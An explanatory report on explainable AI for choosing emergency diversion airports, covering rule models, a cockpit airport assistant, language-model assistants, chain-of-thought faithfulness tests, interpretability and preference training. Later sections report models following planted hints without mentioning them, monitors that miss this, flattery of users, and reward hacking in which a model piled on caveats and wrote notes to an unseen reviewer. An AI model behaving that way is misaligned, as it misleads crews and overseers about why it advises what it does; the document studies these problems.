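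The shape of the conditions also affects how readable they are. A "hyperrectangle" condition sets a lower and an upper bound for each input, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, which translates directly into "if the crosswind is between 5 and 15 knots and …". A "hyperellipsoid" condition matches when (x − μ)ᵀA⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ 1, where μ is the centre of an ellipsoid and the matrix A sets its size and tilt. It can follow relations between inputs, but it can't be put into a sentence. With 21 inputs, a hyperrectangle needs at most 42 numbers, while a hyperellipsoid that can tilt freely needs 252.

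### Rules against a neural network

*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compared both types of rule with a neural network. The data came from an online survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios for an Airbus A320. Seven factors described each airport, including crosswind, remaining fuel and the margin between runway length and braking distance. Twelve scenarios were too few for training, so the researchers recombined the airports into 7,140 new scenarios and labelled them by their similarity to the originals.

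| Model | Accuracy | Form of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with ellipsoid conditions | 86.3% | Rules that are hard to put into words |
| Neural network | 82.2% | No rules |
| Rules with box conditions | 78.3% | Threshold rules |

Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoid rules offer the best balance of accuracy and transparency, but the rules that a pilot could read came last. The paper does not report how many rules the systems contained or how long the rules were, so its evidence on readability is the type of model used, not the rules that training produced.

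The accuracy figures are weak evidence of agreement with pilots. The survey covered 36 airports, and 7,140 is the number of ways to choose three of them. Test scenarios therefore contained the same airports as training scenarios in new combinations. A formula supplied the labels, so a model could score well by recovering the formula. The box rules also found the correct airport in 84% of cases when it was listed first but only 76% when it was listed third, although the order should make no difference.

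Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies used the same survey in an earlier paper, *Wings of Wisdom*. They trained a system on 1,000 scenarios and settled on 163 ellipsoid rules, about one for every six scenarios. The system chose the labelled airport roughly 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and its training was unstable.

Djartov (2025), in *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, then replaced the survey with simulation. For each dataset he generated 250,000 scenarios with changing weather, fuel and technical faults, and labelled them with his own scoring function in place of a panel of experts. A system of 20 rules did no better than chance when trained to pick the best of five airports directly, but became usable when it scored each airport and he ranked the scores. The table shows the credit for each model's top choice, from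 0 for the worst airport to 1 for the best in equal steps. The data include moderate errors in the forecast weather.

| Model | Five airports | Fifteen airports |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 20 rules | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| About 650 rules | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 20 shallow decision trees | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 deeper decision trees | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.96 |

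With five airports, each place in the ranking is worth 0.25. On average, the 20-rule system's top choice was one place below the best, and the network's top choice was less than half a place below. The network clearly beat the rules here, whereas it lost to the ellipsoid rules in the 2026 comparison. Using 650 rules instead of 20 made the system much harder to read and brought no gain. Djartov recommends strongly considering the 20-rule system as a compromise.

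Even 20 rules take some time to read, since each has a weight for all 19 inputs. The inputs can also be hard to interpret. The average distance to the closest airports was among the most important inputs for nearly every model, which surprised Djartov. In the simulated data, it reflected both how many alternatives were nearby and whether they were likely to share the same weather. A pilot could read this input in a rule and still not know which of the two had determined the ranking.

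The scoring function used to produce the labels was explicit. Djartov trained a model to imitate it for speed, because a trained model can answer almost at once, while simulating many variations of the weather takes too long in an emergency. Speed is a good reason to learn how conditions may develop, but a weaker reason to replace an explicit rule for how much each condition should count.

### How DLR's airport assistant ranks and explains

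DLR's other diversion aid uses explicit scoring. Niermann, Küls and colleagues, in *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, describe an application for a tablet mounted in the cockpit. It evaluates 16 categories of information, including weather, runways, traffic, airline rules and passenger handling, and gives each parameter a weight. The crew selects one of four modes, which changes the weights:

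- Situational Awareness runs in the background with fairly even weights, and puts somewhat more on forecast weather, types of approach and the capacity of the airport and airspace.
- Medical stresses flying time, weather, the medical care available and the journey from the airport to the hospital.
- Technical stresses types of approach, flying time, spare runway and taxiway dimensions, and maintenance.
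- Land ASAP stresses the weather on arrival, the remaining flying time and the approaches that the crew and aircraft can still manage.

The assistant normally suggests only airports that lie within the limits set by the manufacturer, the authorities and the airline. This filter serves the same purpose as the product R·W in f but is easier to understand, because a fogbound airport drops out of the list instead of scoring 0.3. If no airport is within limits, the assistant proposes those with the lowest risk and warns the crew. Niermann and colleagues do not publish the weights or the exact formula, so outsiders cannot recalculate a ranking.

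The map shows the three best airports in green, yellow and pink. The ring around each symbol is fuller for a higher rating, so a crew can see whether the second-best airport is rated close to the best. A table beside the map lists the parameters, most influential first. In compare mode, parameters that are the same for all three airports turn grey and move to the end. For A and B in the worked example, runway and weather would turn grey and the hospital would remain, which is a faithful answer to "Why A rather than B?".

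Pilots can also replace the third airport with one of their own, the "pilot's choice", and ask why the assistant prefers the others, so they supply the B in the question themselves. They can check the source and age of every item too, which would help them notice a weather report from before the fog.

### The argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for models readable by design in 2019. She argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. A post-hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If explanations are right in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% are wrong. A captain may therefore get a convincing explanation for a recommendation that is one of the wrong ones.

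Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. She finds that when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once developers have prepared the data carefully. In one of her examples, three rules on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used. Her general reason is that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding that model can take much more effort than training a neural network, but developers can then use it to find and correct errors in the data.

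Choosing a diversion airport looks like a favourable case for readable models, since runway length, wind and flying time are structured and meaningful data. DLR's results only partly support Rudin. Producing a ranking instead of a single answer made the 20-rule system workable, which fits her point about careful preparation, but the neural network still did better on the same data. Djartov tried only a few kinds of readable model, so a better one may exist, but a manufacturer would have to find it or accept weaker performance.

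Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and speech. Nobody has written a short list of rules that finds a runway in raw pixels or turns a noisy radio call into a clearance, and neural networks do both well. Rudin's group has responded with image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and display the matches. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, although two patches that the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. A designer can also split the task, using a network to predict from data whether the weather at A will stay above minima and the two-rule list to rank the airports. The ranking would be fully readable, but if the network wrongly output W = 1, the list would use that value with no sign of the error.

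Another objection is that a model's readability depends on its size as much as its type. Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. DLR's system, for example, has 650 rules. A pilot needs only the rules that apply to the present case, which may be few, but a certifier has to consider all of them and how they overlap.

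Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that rule-based controller agents are transparent but rarely check whether a plan remains safe when conditions vary. Their agent, Mallard, runs each proposed solution through a simulation with random variation. A controller can still read the rules, but the evidence that a plan is safe comes from the simulation, which the controller cannot check by reading.

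### Readable rules with the wrong priorities

A person can understand a rule completely and still object to it. The controllers in Project Bluebird found Hawk easy to follow, which is how they noticed that it was too cautious. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind might catch up, although the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". In another case it kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. Procter and colleagues report that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust if it doesn't work to their standards.

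Rules learned from data reflect the priorities in that data. DLR's survey gave no reason for the diversion, and its seven factors did not include medical care. A readable rule learned from this survey could therefore recommend an airport with a long runway and little crosswind but no hospital nearby, even for a flight carrying a sick passenger. Pilots could easily overlook this omission because a rule displays only its inputs.

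Rules written by experts can contain questionable priorities too. DLR's airport assistant favours airports ahead of the aircraft, partly because the aircraft covers about 14 kilometres in every minute the crew spends deciding. But Niermann and colleagues also found that crews accept an airport ahead more readily, particularly within about 30 degrees of the current heading, and they acknowledge that the best choice may lie behind. The weight corrects the ranking if it reflects the lost time, but builds the crews' bias into the advice if it reflects what they like to see. The number on the screen would look the same in both cases. Crews can change the priority of a factor, but in an emergency they would first have to notice that the weight was wrong.

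## Language models that explain their own advice

A language model can give reasons that are as easy to read as a written rule, but the calculation behind its advice is as opaque as that of any other large neural network. It learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A model connected to flight data could supply much of what EASA wants in a relevant explanation and shorten the explanation when the crew is busy, and a captain could ask why it didn't recommend another option. But the model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so even fluent, correct reasons may not be what produced the advice.

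According to Airbus (2026), the partnership it signed with the French company Mistral AI in May gives it licences for all of Mistral's products, the right to run the models on its own computers and influence over what Mistral develops. Airbus lists four areas of use: technical documents, engineering and design, models on board aircraft and spacecraft, and military applications. Its example for on-board use is automatic object recognition, not conversation with pilots. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reports that an AI specialist at Airbus also lists pilot assistance among the first applications. La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reports that the partners added cybersecurity in November.

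### Answers with a page reference

Most cockpit prototypes combine a language model with a search of the aircraft's manuals, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It works in four steps:

1. Software splits the manuals into short passages and converts each into a vector d, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. It converts the pilot's question into a vector q in the same way.
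3. It selects the passages most similar to the question, for instance those with the highest value of q·d / (|q|·|d|).
4. It adds them to the prompt, and the model generates an answer that can cite them.

The pilot gets advice with a page reference and can check whether the page supports it.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects OpenAI's GPT-4o to a flight simulator and the manuals of an Airbus A320neo. The system gives the model ten retrieved passages, along with flight data, warnings, and the runways and weather at nearby airports. In one scenario, with more fuel in one wing than the other, it identified a possible leak and ranked diversion airports by runway length, weather and distance. All three professional pilots who tried it valued the diversion options. One, who flies the A320, said other systems do not tell him where he can go "and for which reasons".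 The paper does not report how often the rankings were right or test whether the stated reasons determined them.

The same Stanford laboratory later tested an assistant that searches manuals in a real aircraft. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two emergency scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The team was still analysing the results in January 2026.

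Retrieval can fail before the model starts its answer. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) notes that many wrong or incomplete answers in evaluations result from missing or poor retrieval. If the search returns the page for a different engine variant, the answer can match its source and still be wrong for the aircraft.

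The model can also invent a fact even when the right manual is available. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues asked 23 pilots to fly a fully loaded Beech G36 out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a simulation set at 39°C. One group had a voice assistant based on Claude 3 Opus that could search the aircraft's manuals. In the second scenario, only two of the eleven pilots in this group used it. Both received invented advice about the flaps, which contributed to their crashes. The handbook required flaps up, but the assistant recommended a setting that suits most training aircraft.

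Most of the nine pilots who ignored the assistant also crashed, so the experiment does not show that the assistant raised the accident rate. It does show how an invented fact can do harm, because the assistant's answer confirmed a false belief that many pilots already held. A second group had a system that compared the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings unprompted, and all the pilots in that group climbed to safety. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, so its errors are weak evidence of how often current models invent facts.

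### Emergency procedures from memory

Tests of newer models show how much they know about aviation without a manual. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions. The best, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly, while aviation professionals scored roughly 95% in an informal conference quiz. Half the questions concern airport ground operations, and some of the answer keys were wrong, so the score is only a rough guide to performance on the flight deck.

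*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on tasks closer to a pilot's actual work. Twelve models acted as pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit, reading instruments and setting switches in 73 emergency tasks on two light aircraft. Each model attempted every task three times. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. The models received no handbook text, so the results may understate what they could do with retrieval.

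| Model | Successful runs | Tasks completed in all three runs | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (lowest) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

In two thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical outcomes, such as restarting the engine, but left other required items undone. The variation between runs is more troubling for certification. In 31% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others, often leaving out a step it had carried out in another run. A pilot who saw the assistant handle an electrical fire correctly in training could not assume it would do so again.

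Yuan and colleagues also read the reasoning text in 557 failed runs by four models. In 39% of them, the model gave a reason for an action that contradicted the handbook. Two of these reasons sound like things an experienced pilot might say. DeepSeek's V4 Pro left a standby battery off while restoring power, on the grounds that switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. Qwen3.7-max treated an active fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out.

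Several models gave the same wrong reasons, mostly in four of the 12 types of emergency. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on those four types, compared with 80% on a set of control tasks. A second model would therefore be a weak check on the first one's explanation in these cases, because both may share a general belief about aircraft that is false for the aircraft in question.

### Planting a hint

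A wrong reason is still faithful if the model did leave the battery off because of it. To test faithfulness, researchers plant an influence themselves so that they know what influenced the output.

Research on language models' explanations usually examines the chain of thought, the step-by-step working that many models generate before the answer. Given a prompt x, the model produces the working c with probability p(c | x) and then the answer y with probability p(y | x, c). Because x appears in both terms, something in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the working. It can also bias the working towards arguments for an answer the prompt already made likely.

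Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an opinion attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the stated reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues turned this into a count in 2025:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
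2. Ask it again with a hint that points to another option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

By Young's account, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with the size of the model. The type of hint made a large difference:

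| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

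The top two hints are the most likely to have counterparts in a cockpit. A captain who says he is leaning towards B gives the adviser an expert's opinion, and an adviser that recommended B ten minutes ago still has that answer in the conversation. If either one decides the recommendation, the captain may believe the adviser chose B for its good runway when it only repeated his preference or its own earlier answer.

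These percentages depend on the judging method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A combination of keyword search and three other models gave 82.6% overall, and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with Sonnet's 68.3% for that model. A regulator who set a minimum rate would also have to specify the judging method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is also nearly twice the earlier figure, probably in part because his hints were more explicit.

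A keyword search found the hint mentioned in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% for the reasoning and zero for the final answer. A cockpit display with room for one line would show the final answer, so an engineer reading the full log might find an influence on the advice that the crew had no chance to see.

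In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. Suppose a data feed labels airport B "preferred" in 100 simulated diversions. The model recommends B 45 times, and in 30 of these its reasons omit the label. If it recommends B five times in another 100 without the label, its score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. For simple hints, the 11 models scored between 0.03 and 0.38, with GPT-5.5 the highest.

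When models had to work out the hint, for example by solving an arithmetic puzzle, the measure fell close to zero for most of them. One explanation is that a model that cannot do the calculation in a single pass has to write it down, where a reader can see it. Another, which Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may be less likely to follow a hint once it has to reason about it openly. Models also differ in how hard a problem must be before they need to write out their working. Claude Opus 4.8 multiplied long numbers almost as well without written working as with it, so a more capable model may leave less for a reader to check.

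This suggests treating some parts of a diversion adviser's explanation differently from others. The model probably has to write out a fuel calculation over several legs, and the crew can check the figures. But it can favour the first airport on a list without calculating anything, so that influence need not appear in its explanation.

A second model that monitors the reasoning may not help much either. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna to detect whether other models had tailored their answers to a preference they could discover. The monitor's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, well short of a perfect 1.0. Access to the reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference came from the user, but did not clearly improve it when the preference came from a software tool. The tool case is closer to the flight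 deck, where an adviser would normally receive its airport list from a tool.

Engineers can also edit a model's chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought and measures their effect on what follows. An engineer could, for example, change "A has a hospital" to "A has no hospital" and let the model continue. If the model still recommended A without correcting the error, that would suggest that the sentence had little influence on the choice.

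### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers bypass the text and examine the network's internal values. A single value usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the values x at one layer as a combination of features z:

z = max(0, W·x + b)

x̂ = V·z + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ·Σ zᵢ. The first term keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x, and the second pushes most features to zero. People or other models then label each feature from the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

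For the adviser, the result might be a list of active features labelled "hospital", "fog" and "runway length". An active hospital feature shows that the model represents the hospital, but not that the hospital determined its recommendation. To test that, an engineer has to suppress the feature and see whether the recommendation changes.

Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, produces a graph of how a model's internal features influence one another on a single prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In another case, the user suggested an answer to a problem too hard for the model, and the graph showed the model working backwards from that answer to an intermediate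 step that would lead to it. Tests with planted hints show that a stated reason is incomplete, and these graphs can also show how the model reached its answer.

But Anthropic's researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original method also didn't explain how the model's attention mechanism selects which parts of the prompt to use, and a preference for the first airport on a list could easily arise at that stage.

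Sparse autoencoders have failed to outperform simpler methods in some practical tests. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that simple linear classifiers applied directly to a model's internal values detected harmful requests better than classifiers based on autoencoder features, particularly on unfamiliar data. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. That year, Kantamneni and colleagues also found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods across 113 datasets. These results concern detection, so autoencoder features may still help engineers form hypotheses about why a model made an unexpected recommendation.

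In 2026 Anthropic introduced a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal numerical values into sentences. Judging by its title, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) disputes that this counts as explanation. The sentences also come from a trained model, so they would need their own faithfulness test before being shown to a pilot.

All these methods require access to the network's internal values. A manufacturer that rents a model over the internet normally lacks this access, but Airbus could get it more easily because it has the right to run Mistral's models on its own computers.

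### When the order of the list decides

Suppose a language model advises the crew with the sick passenger. Its prompt contains the data for A and B, in that order, and a manual page that tells crews to prefer a suitable airport with a hospital nearby. The model outputs "Divert to A. Runway and weather are suitable, and a hospital is nearby" and cites the page. Every statement is true, and A has the higher score under f, but the model picked A only because it was the first usable airport on the list.

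| Check | Result | Does it expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited page | The page exists and supports the advice | No |
| Compare the stated facts with the airport data | All are correct | No |
| Compare the advice with f | A scores 0.9 and B 0.7 | No |
| Repeat the request unchanged | A again, with the same reason | No |
| Ask the model whether the order mattered | More text that may be unfaithful | Not reliably |
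| Remove the manual page | Still A | Only in part |
| Swap the hospital from A to B in the data | Still A, although B now scores 0.9 and A 0.7 | Yes |
| List B first | B, perhaps citing the same page | Yes |

Removing the page shows that the model did not need it to choose A. The explanation could still be true, because the model could have learned in training that sick passengers need hospitals and chosen A for that reason. Swapping the hospital rules this out, and reversing the list identifies the actual cause. The checks available to a crew in flight fail. The two that succeed require someone to change the input and rerun the model, and they are the only ones that test EXP-17's "validity" in the stricter sense of faithfulness.

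An ordinary accuracy test could also miss the fault. If the software sorts airports by distance and the nearest is the best in 90% of the test cases, a model that always picks the first one listed will score 90%. Shuffling the lists would cut its score to about 50% with two airports per list and 20% with five.

The recommendation may also change by chance, so reversing the list once is not enough to show that order affects it. Engineers could run each order 20 times. If the model chose airport A 19 times with A listed first and 18 times with airport B listed first, the order would have little effect. If A's count dropped from 19 to four, the effect would be large. Five airports can be listed in 120 orders, but five rotations of the list are enough to put each airport in every position once.

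It is unclear how often the order of the options decides a real model's advice. Young also tested a hint that only moved a wrong answer to the top of the options. It changed the answer to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%, and some of those changes may have been random. A prompt with 15 airports and pages of weather data is very different from a question with four options, so a developer would have to measure the effect on the adviser itself. Reordering tests for only one irrelevant influence, and an airport's fame or the captain's choice of words would each need a separate test.

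A different design avoids much of the problem. Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young describes, have a language model translate a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs. Similarly, an airport adviser could use the model only to read each airport's documents separately and output R, W and M, and leave the ranking to f. The order of the list could then no longer affect the ranking. The model could still misread a weather report and output the wrong W, but a pilot can check that value against the report. However, the adviser would lose the flexibility that makes language models attractive, because it could not consider a strike at the hospital or anything else that f leaves out.

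## Training a system to follow human preferences and intentions

An engineer fixes the priorities of an adviser that ranks airports with f by choosing the weights 0.6 and 0.2. A language model that can also consider a strike at the hospital has no such weights to set, so its developers have to train it towards the priorities they want. The main alignment techniques take those priorities from people's choices between outputs, from written principles or from the behaviour of experts.

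### Fitting a reward to people's choices

People often find it easier to choose between two outputs than to give each one a mark. Bradley and Terry published a statistical model of such choices in 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden score, now usually called a reward, and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose pilots compare airports A and B for the sick passenger and choose A in 88 of 100 comparisons. The gap that fits these choices is r(A) − r(B) = ln(88/12), or about 2. If the gap were zero, pilots would choose each airport equally often, and if it were 4, they would choose A in about 98 of 100 comparisons.

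The gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. If every pilot agreed that A was very slightly better, the fitted gap would be infinite, but if they split over a life-threatening question, it would be small. The model also uses only differences between rewards. If fog closes both airports, A is still 0.2 ahead of B under f, as it was in good weather. A system cannot learn from comparisons between A and B alone that both have become unusable. Raters would need a third option, such as "neither".

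The modern use of this idea dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games with it. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The system acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase its predicted reward.
2. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one.
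3. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, the 88 choices for A would imply a gap of about 2.5 instead of 2, so the reward depends partly on a guess about the raters.

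For language models, developers fit the reward model by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

averaged over all comparisons. Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating the result as an absolute measure of quality. It recommends testing a reward model on unseen comparisons, on whether its probabilities match how often people choose each option, and on how the system behaves after training with it.

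### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model π to produce answers with high reward, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how much that costs. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those people compared. The formula has an exact solution:

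π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only A and B to choose from and a reward gap of 2, the solution gives these results:

| β | Recommends A, if the starting model did so in 50% of cases | Recommends A, if the starting model did so in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 23% |
| 1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 86% |

The pilots' preference is the same in every row, so whether the trained model usually recommends A also depends on β and on the starting model's tendencies, neither of which comes from the pilots.

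Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the exact solution to remove a step. If it links every reward to a best model, then a model's own probabilities imply a reward, and developers can fit those probabilities to the comparisons directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

−log σ( β·log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β·log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the airport example with β = 1 and an even start, the loss is lowest when the model recommends A in 88% of cases, the same result as in the table. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. It is simpler to run, but it leaves an inspector without a separate reward model to examine. With one, the inspector could at least score airports that nobody has compared and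 check whether the scores make sense. With DPO, the inspector has to work out the implied reward from two sets of probabilities.

### Written principles and expert behaviour

Collecting thousands of comparisons from airline pilots would be slow and expensive. In 2022, Anthropic introduced an alternative, constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and developers train it on the revised versions. A model then uses the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace some or all of the human choices in the reward model's training data.

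For the airport adviser, one principle might be "prefer the airport that gets the patient to suitable care soonest, provided runway and weather are within limits". A regulator could read and dispute that sentence far more easily than 10,000 comparisons. But the adviser learns only from examples of the principle being applied. If the model that made the comparisons counted flying time and ignored the ambulance journey, the adviser would learn to do the same, and reading the principle would not reveal the error.

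A third source is what experts already do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell described in 2000, looks for a reward R under which the expert's behaviour πₑ is at least as good as any alternative π:

E[Σ R | πₑ] ≥ E[Σ R | π] for every π

Many rewards satisfy this, including one that is zero everywhere, so developers need further assumptions to choose between them. Suppose an airline's records show that captains with sick passengers nearly always chose airports with a hospital nearby. If the airline also had staff at those airports, the records fit both a captain who cares about the patient and one who cares about the airline's costs. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because people cannot demonstrate some tasks, such as moving a robot with many joints. Pilots can demonstrate a diversion, but they rarely have to divert, and a flight record shows the airport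 they chose but not the others they considered.

### Current practice

Leading developers now combine several of these methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) describes three kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training on text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests and use the right format. Preference tuning, by RLHF or related methods such as DPO, mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind, uses tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems.

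A diversion adviser would need the second and third kinds for different parts of its job. Software can check whether the model calculated the fuel remaining at A correctly, but it can't check whether A was the better choice unless someone first writes down what "better" means. The developer would then have a formula like f and could use it directly.

### A rare emergency inside a good average

From ordinary medical diversions, a reward model may learn to rank an airport near a hospital above one that is 15 minutes closer. With smoke in the cabin, the extra 15 minutes could be fatal, and the crew needs the nearest usable runway. Suppose this emergency appears in one comparison in 10,000 and the reward model gets it wrong every time. Those errors would lower its overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 2,000 random comparisons would have an 82% chance of containing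 no such case.

Developers can expose this fault by writing extra comparisons for emergencies and reporting those results separately, but only for emergencies they think of. Preference training improves average performance without limiting the error in any one case. If pilots prefer the new version's advice in 70% of comparisons, the remaining 30% could include slightly clumsy wording or a recommendation to land in fog. Those two faults fall into very different FAA severity classes, but the usual loss counts each as one lost comparison. Hard limits at run time can block some of the dangerous outputs, but developers have to add them outside the training.

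*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out a mismatch between how developers fit a reward model and how they use it. They fit it to predict choices between existing outputs, then use it to train a system that produces new ones. If the reward model overrates a type of answer that rarely appears in the comparisons, the error has little effect on its predictions, but reinforcement learning can find such answers and train the system to produce them all the time.

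### Whose preferences, and from what chair

Captains, airlines, dispatchers (ground staff who plan and follow flights) and regulators want different things from a diversion. Suppose captains choose airport A in 88 of 100 comparisons, and dispatchers choose B in 80 of 100 because the airline has staff at B. If a developer pools equal numbers of both, A wins 54% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap drops from 2 for captains alone to 0.16. The reward model would then score the airports nearly equally, although both groups had a clear preference.

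*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons, which would keep the captains' and the dispatchers' priorities apart. Someone still has to decide whose model applies when captains and dispatchers disagree. The method suits regulators even less well, because they mostly set limits, such as a legal fuel minimum, that no amount of convenience can outweigh.

Raters also judge from a desk rather than a cockpit. The contractors in the 2017 experiments read a description of one or two sentences and spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips, which is long enough to see whether a simulated robot is walking. But the effects of choosing an airport can take an hour to appear, and a rater who reads "divert to A" never learns what happened to the patient. DLR's airport survey gives about 1,650 pairwise comparisons, but they cover only 12 situations, and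 the participants didn't have to handle radio calls, alarms or a falling fuel gauge.

### Flattery and gaming the reward

Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to reward agreement. Suppose that, between two equally good airports, raters choose the one the captain already favours 60% of the time. Agreement then adds about 0.4 to the reward. If the captain leans towards B, A's lead of 2 shrinks to 1.6 and the adviser should still recommend A. If A's lead is only 0.2, B scores higher. Flattery would therefore affect close decisions most, where a second opinion is most useful to the captain. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found too flattering, and later attributed the problem partly to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

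A system can also learn to earn reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The company had added a reward to encourage honesty, and the model earned it by adding large numbers of disclaimers and caveats to its answers. It also began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. A system trained with a similar reward to recommend diversion airports might label every airport "weather uncertain", leaving the crew unable to tell when the weather really was uncertain.

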